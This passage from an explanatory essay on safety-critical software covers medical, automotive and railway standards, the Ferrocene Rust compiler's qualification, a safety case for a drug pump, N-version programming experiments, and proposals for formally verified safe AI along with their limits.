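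A strict language is more useful once the class is settled. For Class C code, the standard lists items the manufacturer must check where they apply, including initial variable values, memory management, event order and fault handling. In safe Rust, the compiler rejects any use of an uninitialized variable and rules out most memory errors. A type like `Primed` can enforce an order of events. For fault handling, the compiler can make the programmer write a response, but a person has to judge whether that response is right for the patient.

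Manufacturers must also specify what they need from each piece of third-party software, including every crate a Rust program imports, and review its published list of bugs. One team leader told LeVasseur that his company uses crates to get started quickly and tries to remove them from critical parts later. Hazard analysis follows a separate standard, ISO 14971. IEC 62304 does not cover the device's final validation, which checks whether it suits its users and patients.

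### Cars

ISO 26262 grades vehicle functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, according to how severe an accident would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it. At all four levels, it highly recommends "enforcement of strong typing" as part of a project's coding rules. According to a note, this is for languages in which strong typing is not inherent. A team using C therefore needs a rulebook, such as MISRA C, and a tool to check the code against it, while a team using Ada or Rust can cite the compiler as evidence for many of the same rules.

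A firmware engineer who builds mobile robots under the industrial standard IEC 61508 told LeVasseur that Rust's compiler does roughly 90 per cent of the checks his team used to do with external tools. This is one engineer's estimate, and the share of the robot's hazards that the compiler addresses may be very different.

In ISO 26262, hazard analysis comes before the code and starts from what the vehicle does. Some hazards involve no malfunction. If a camera mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and the car brakes hard on a motorway, every component may have worked as designed. Type checking does not help with these hazards, which engineers handle under another standard, ISO 21448.

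### What Ferrocene's certificates cover

Ferrocene is a version of the Rust compiler for safety-critical work, led by the company Ferrous Systems. farnz (2023), in *Ferrocene released as open source*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, explains a distinction that is easy to miss. Assessors certify a component that runs in the machine, but they qualify a compiler, which only helps to build it. Ferrocene (2026) gives this scope for the release of 16 October 2026:

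| | Compiler | Part of the core library |
|---|---|---|
| Cars (ISO 26262) | ASIL D, the highest | ASIL B |
| Industry (IEC 61508) | SIL 3, the second highest | SIL 2 |
| Medical devices (IEC 62304) | Class C, the highest | None listed |
| Aircraft (DO-178C) | Supports customers' own certification up to level C | None listed |

Nearly every Rust program uses the core library, which contains basic types such as `Option` and `Result`. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.02.0 now available!* reports that the certified part of the library grew from 2,903 functions to 5,169 in that release. A team building an ASIL D braking function therefore has a compiler qualified for that level but a library certified two levels lower, and the team must supply the remaining evidence for the library.

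Since version 26.05.0, the Ferrocene compiler can warn developers when their code uses an uncertified function. According to Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!*, developers can turn the warning off for a particular function if they want to argue for its safety themselves. This is another way to bypass a check, but an assessor can search for it and ask to see the argument. The same release certified the `panic!` macro, which makes a program panic, so engineers can now rely on it to work as documented.

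Some Rust tools are unqualified or missing. Ferrous Systems' *What is Ferrocene?* notes that Cargo, the program most Rust developers use to build their software, is not qualified, though developers can call the compiler directly. Aircraft software at level A needs MC/DC measurement, but LeVasseur reports that the Rust Project removed an early version from the compiler because nobody was maintaining it, and that companies are now working to bring it back.

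To qualify a compiler, its makers also need a description of the language to test it against. Rust had no suitable description, so Ferrous Systems wrote one. *The Ferrocene Language Specification is here* explains that the document records what the compiler already does, and that if the two differ, the document will change. *Adopting the FLS* (2025) announced that the Rust Project was taking over the specification. This approach was practical, but tests against such a document show that the compiler is predictable, which is weaker than showing that its rules are sound. Ferrocene 26.05.0 incorporated Rust 1.93.0, which still accepted the faulty `cheat` function in the previous section. Since Ferrocene is fully compatible with the main compiler, it presumably accepted `cheat` too. Ferrocene's customers get a list of known problems to work around.

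In September 2026, Ferrocene's makers announced a certification package for railway signalling software. In Ferrocene's *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Railway Signaling* (2026), managing director Felix Gilcher says that using Rust in such software "goes beyond the language itself" and requires qualified tools and processes.

### The US guidance on memory-safe languages

In June 2025, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly urged software makers to consider memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages the most comprehensive mitigation for memory-related vulnerabilities. The main evidence, as reported by Information Security Buzz, is that memory errors account for 66 to 75 per cent of the published vulnerabilities on major platforms.

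This is a claim about security, since the percentage counts vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit, regardless of what the software does. The agencies come closest to addressing safety in the announcement from NSA (2025), which lists system crashes among the consequences of memory errors and credits memory-safe languages with better reliability. But a program written in a memory-safe language can still panic, and if it controls a pump, the pump stops.

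The guidance is about memory safety more than type checking, and its examples of memory-safe languages include Python, which has no static type checks of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety* notes that the report does not present these languages as a cure-all. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) had already warned that memory-safe languages do not fully protect even against memory errors.

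Security still matters to patients, because an attacker who takes over a pump through the hospital network can change the dose. The guidance is good evidence for security, which is one part of an argument that the pump is safe.

### A safety argument for a pump

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a manufacturer might use one to claim that a pump cannot deliver an overdose because of a software error.

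The claim depends heavily on what "software error" means. If it covers only code that departs from its specification, then a fifth dose is not an error when the pump's specification omits the daily limit. The manufacturer might be able to prove that version of the claim, but the patient could still receive an overdose. In the argument below, "software error" also includes missing or wrong requirements and failures to check inputs or control the motor properly. An overdose is any amount of the drug above the limits that clinicians consider safe for the patient.

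| The claim needs all of these to be true | What types contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements include every necessary dose limit | Nothing | Hazard analysis, review by clinicians |
| 2. The program calculates the rate that the requirements call for | Units, ranges or a full proof | Tests against doses worked out by hand |
| 3. The weight, drug and concentration are right for this patient | A type that only the confirmation routine can create | Input checks, trials with nurses |
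| 4. No other code or attacker corrupts the rate | Memory safety | Review of `unsafe` code and C libraries, network security |
| 5. The motor stops if the program stops | A defined panic | A hardware timer, tests that force a panic |
| 6. The motor delivers the rate the program commands | Nothing | A flow sensor, tests of the finished pump |

Types provide most of the evidence for row 4, a fair amount for row 2 and little for the other rows. Because all six statements have to be true, the engineers cannot be more confident in the claim than they are in the least certain row. If they are 95 per cent sure of row 1, then raising their confidence in row 4 from 90 to 99.9 per cent still leaves them at most 95 per cent sure of the claim.

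Even row 4 takes some work, because an engineer who reviews `unsafe` code needs to know exactly which rules the code must follow, and Rust's documentation leaves some of them out. One of the Rust Project's goals for 2026 is to document more of these rules so that engineers can cite them in safety cases.

Row 5 is easy to forget. A separate chip may drive the motor and keep it turning at the last speed after the main program has panicked. The usual defence is a watchdog, a hardware timer that cuts the power unless the program signals to it regularly. If the pump can deliver up to 1,200 mL per hour and the timer waits one second, a runaway motor could deliver a third of a millilitre. At 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, that is about 530 micrograms, the amount the 70 kg patient in the earlier example should receive in a minute and a half. A clinician has to decide whether that is tolerable,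 and the engineers can then set the timer accordingly.

A watchdog does not intervene when a program keeps running with the wrong rate. The flow sensor in row 6 can stop the pump in that case if its limit does not come from the calculation that produced the wrong rate.

### Looking for the missing requirement

The first row is the hardest to support. Nancy Leveson developed one method for it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what. Here, the nurse controls the pump's program and the program controls the motor. For each command, they consider whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

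The command `Give_Dose` is dangerous, for example, when the patient has already had four doses that day. A team that considers this case will notice if the code has no daily limit, as long as someone on the team knows the drug needs one.

The last step, asking how the program could give a dose because its count is wrongly below four, can expose subtler faults. A restart might reset the count, much as the Boeing 777's start-up routine lost track of a failed sensor after a restart. Or the count might reset at midnight, as the name `Doses_Today` suggests. A patient could then receive doses at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00, and two more at midnight and 4:00, for a total of six in 24 hours, the same as with no daily limit.

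A limit of "no more than four doses a day" would arguably permit more than four doses within 24 hours if they fell on both sides of midnight. The requirement should have been written as "in any 24 hours". Three tests give the code full MC/DC coverage, and every value in it is well typed. STPA makes analysts spend time on the difference between the program's internal state and what has happened to the patient, though it does not guarantee that they will think of midnight.

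### Limits, inputs and exceptions

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted reused equipment to come with a statement of its operating limits. The same applies to a pump maker that reuses its dosing code in a pump for newborn babies. Suppose the code rounds every rate to the nearest 0.1 mL per hour. For the 70 kg adult, 13.125 becomes 13.1, an error of 0.2 per cent. A premature baby weighing 0.8 kg would need 0.15 mL per hour on the same order and concentration, which the code would round to 0.1 or 0.2, a third too little or a third too much.

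If the original team had used a range type to restrict the code to patients over 30 kg, the first realistic test of the new pump would have failed. The product's written specification should also state the limit.

Range checks on inputs work better when they compare two independent facts. A weight of 25 kg is plausible for some patients but not for a one-year-old, so checking weight against age will catch many mistakes between pounds and kilograms in small children's records. The check is much less useful for adults, whose weights vary widely.

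Designers can test how the machine responds to a failed check by forcing each check to fail while the pump is running and measuring how much drug comes out. This takes less imagination than predicting which check will fail in a hospital, and it would show whether a panic leaves the motor turning.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A backup written by different people, unlike Ariane 501's identical standby unit, might fail at different times from the main system. In N-version programming, several teams independently write their own version of the same program, and the system uses the majority result.

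In the best-known test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked independently, using the same specification. They all wrote in Pascal, a language with strict static types, so every remaining fault had passed a type checker. Each version also had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

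They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extra version that they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on some inputs, eight versions failed together.

Independent programs would almost never do that. The worst version failed on 0.9 per cent of inputs. Even if all 27 had been that bad, the expected number of inputs on which exactly eight failed would be

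1,000,000 × 2,220,075 × 0.009⁸ × 0.991¹⁹ ≈ 0.00008

where 2,220,075 is the number of ways to choose eight versions out of 27. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. They had suspected that people make similar mistakes in the difficult parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions, and when they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

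Algirdas Avižienis, who had championed N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the programming process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

Knight and Leveson answered about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates, and that the critics' best-run study had not reported a test of independence. A NASA study with 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, had tested it and had also rejected it. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Knight and Leveson did not claim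 to have shown that extra versions are useless, and their own figures suggest otherwise:

| | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 0.0007 |
| Three versions with a vote, on average | 0.00004 |
| Three versions, if failures were independent | 0.0000015 at most |

The last row is three times the square of the first because three pairs of versions could fail together. Voting made failures about 18 times rarer, but anyone who assumed in a safety case that the versions fail independently would have predicted a factor of nearly 500.

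One criticism, from Mark Joseph, deserves more sympathy. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the versions failed on an input, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph objected that the system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson replied that, on this view, a program that always stopped would be perfectly reliable. Who is right depends on whether the machine has a safe state. Knight and Leveson mention railway signals near Gothenburg controlled by two different programs. The signals turned red if the programs disagreed, so different wrong answers were harmless.

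Testing cannot easily show how reliable a set of program versions is. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test it for about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure.

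Cost used to be the main objection to N-version programming, but AI has weakened that objection. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to generate many versions of a program from one specification. Versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than versions from different students. Like the students' programs, they will also share any mistake in the specification, so a hundred versions of the painkiller pump's software could all reset their count at midnight. A flow sensor with its own limit, or a syringe that holds only one day's supply, is a better backup against that fault because it does not depend on the count.

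### Formal guarantees for AI systems

Some AI researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from programs to AI systems and their effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

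Suppose an AI system adjusts the infusion rate during treatment. The world model could be a standard formula from pharmacology, in which the level of a drug in the blood during a steady infusion eventually settles at

level = infusion rate / clearance

where clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each minute. The specification could be that the level never exceeds 1 microgram per millilitre. If the clearance is 500 mL per minute, an infusion of 350 micrograms per minute gives a level of 0.7, and the verifier approves it. If this patient's liver is failing and the clearance is only 250, the level rises to 1.4. The proof is still valid, but the patient has had an overdose.

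Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of things as complicated as the human body, or data about their current state, that are accurate enough for the guarantees people would want. This is the same difficulty as with the Ariane trajectory, on a much larger scale. Engineers can at least list the relevant quantities for a pump, but it is hard to say what a formal model could leave out when an AI system gives advice, writes software or runs a laboratory.

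Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the model. They respond in part that a model can be cautious without being exact. If doctors know only that the clearance lies between 200 and 800, the verifier can require the infusion to be safe at 200, which limits it to 200 micrograms per minute. Most patients then receive less drug than they could safely have, and for some drugs a dose that is too low is dangerous as well. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup if the two diverge.

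Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper, and colleagues studied the drawbacks of caution in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their method weighs many theories about the world by how well each fits the data. Before an action, it looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high risk of harm, and blocks the action if that risk is too great. In the pump example, a blood test could rule out a clearance of 200, and the method would then allow a higher rate. They proved that, under stated conditions, the cautious estimate is, with high probability, at least as high as the true risk.

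The bound applies only if the correct theory is among the candidates. It does not apply if, for example, a second drug halves the patient's clearance during treatment and no candidate theory allows for that. The method also takes the limit of 1 microgram per millilitre as given, so if the safe level for a frail patient is 0.5, it will approve infusions that harm them.
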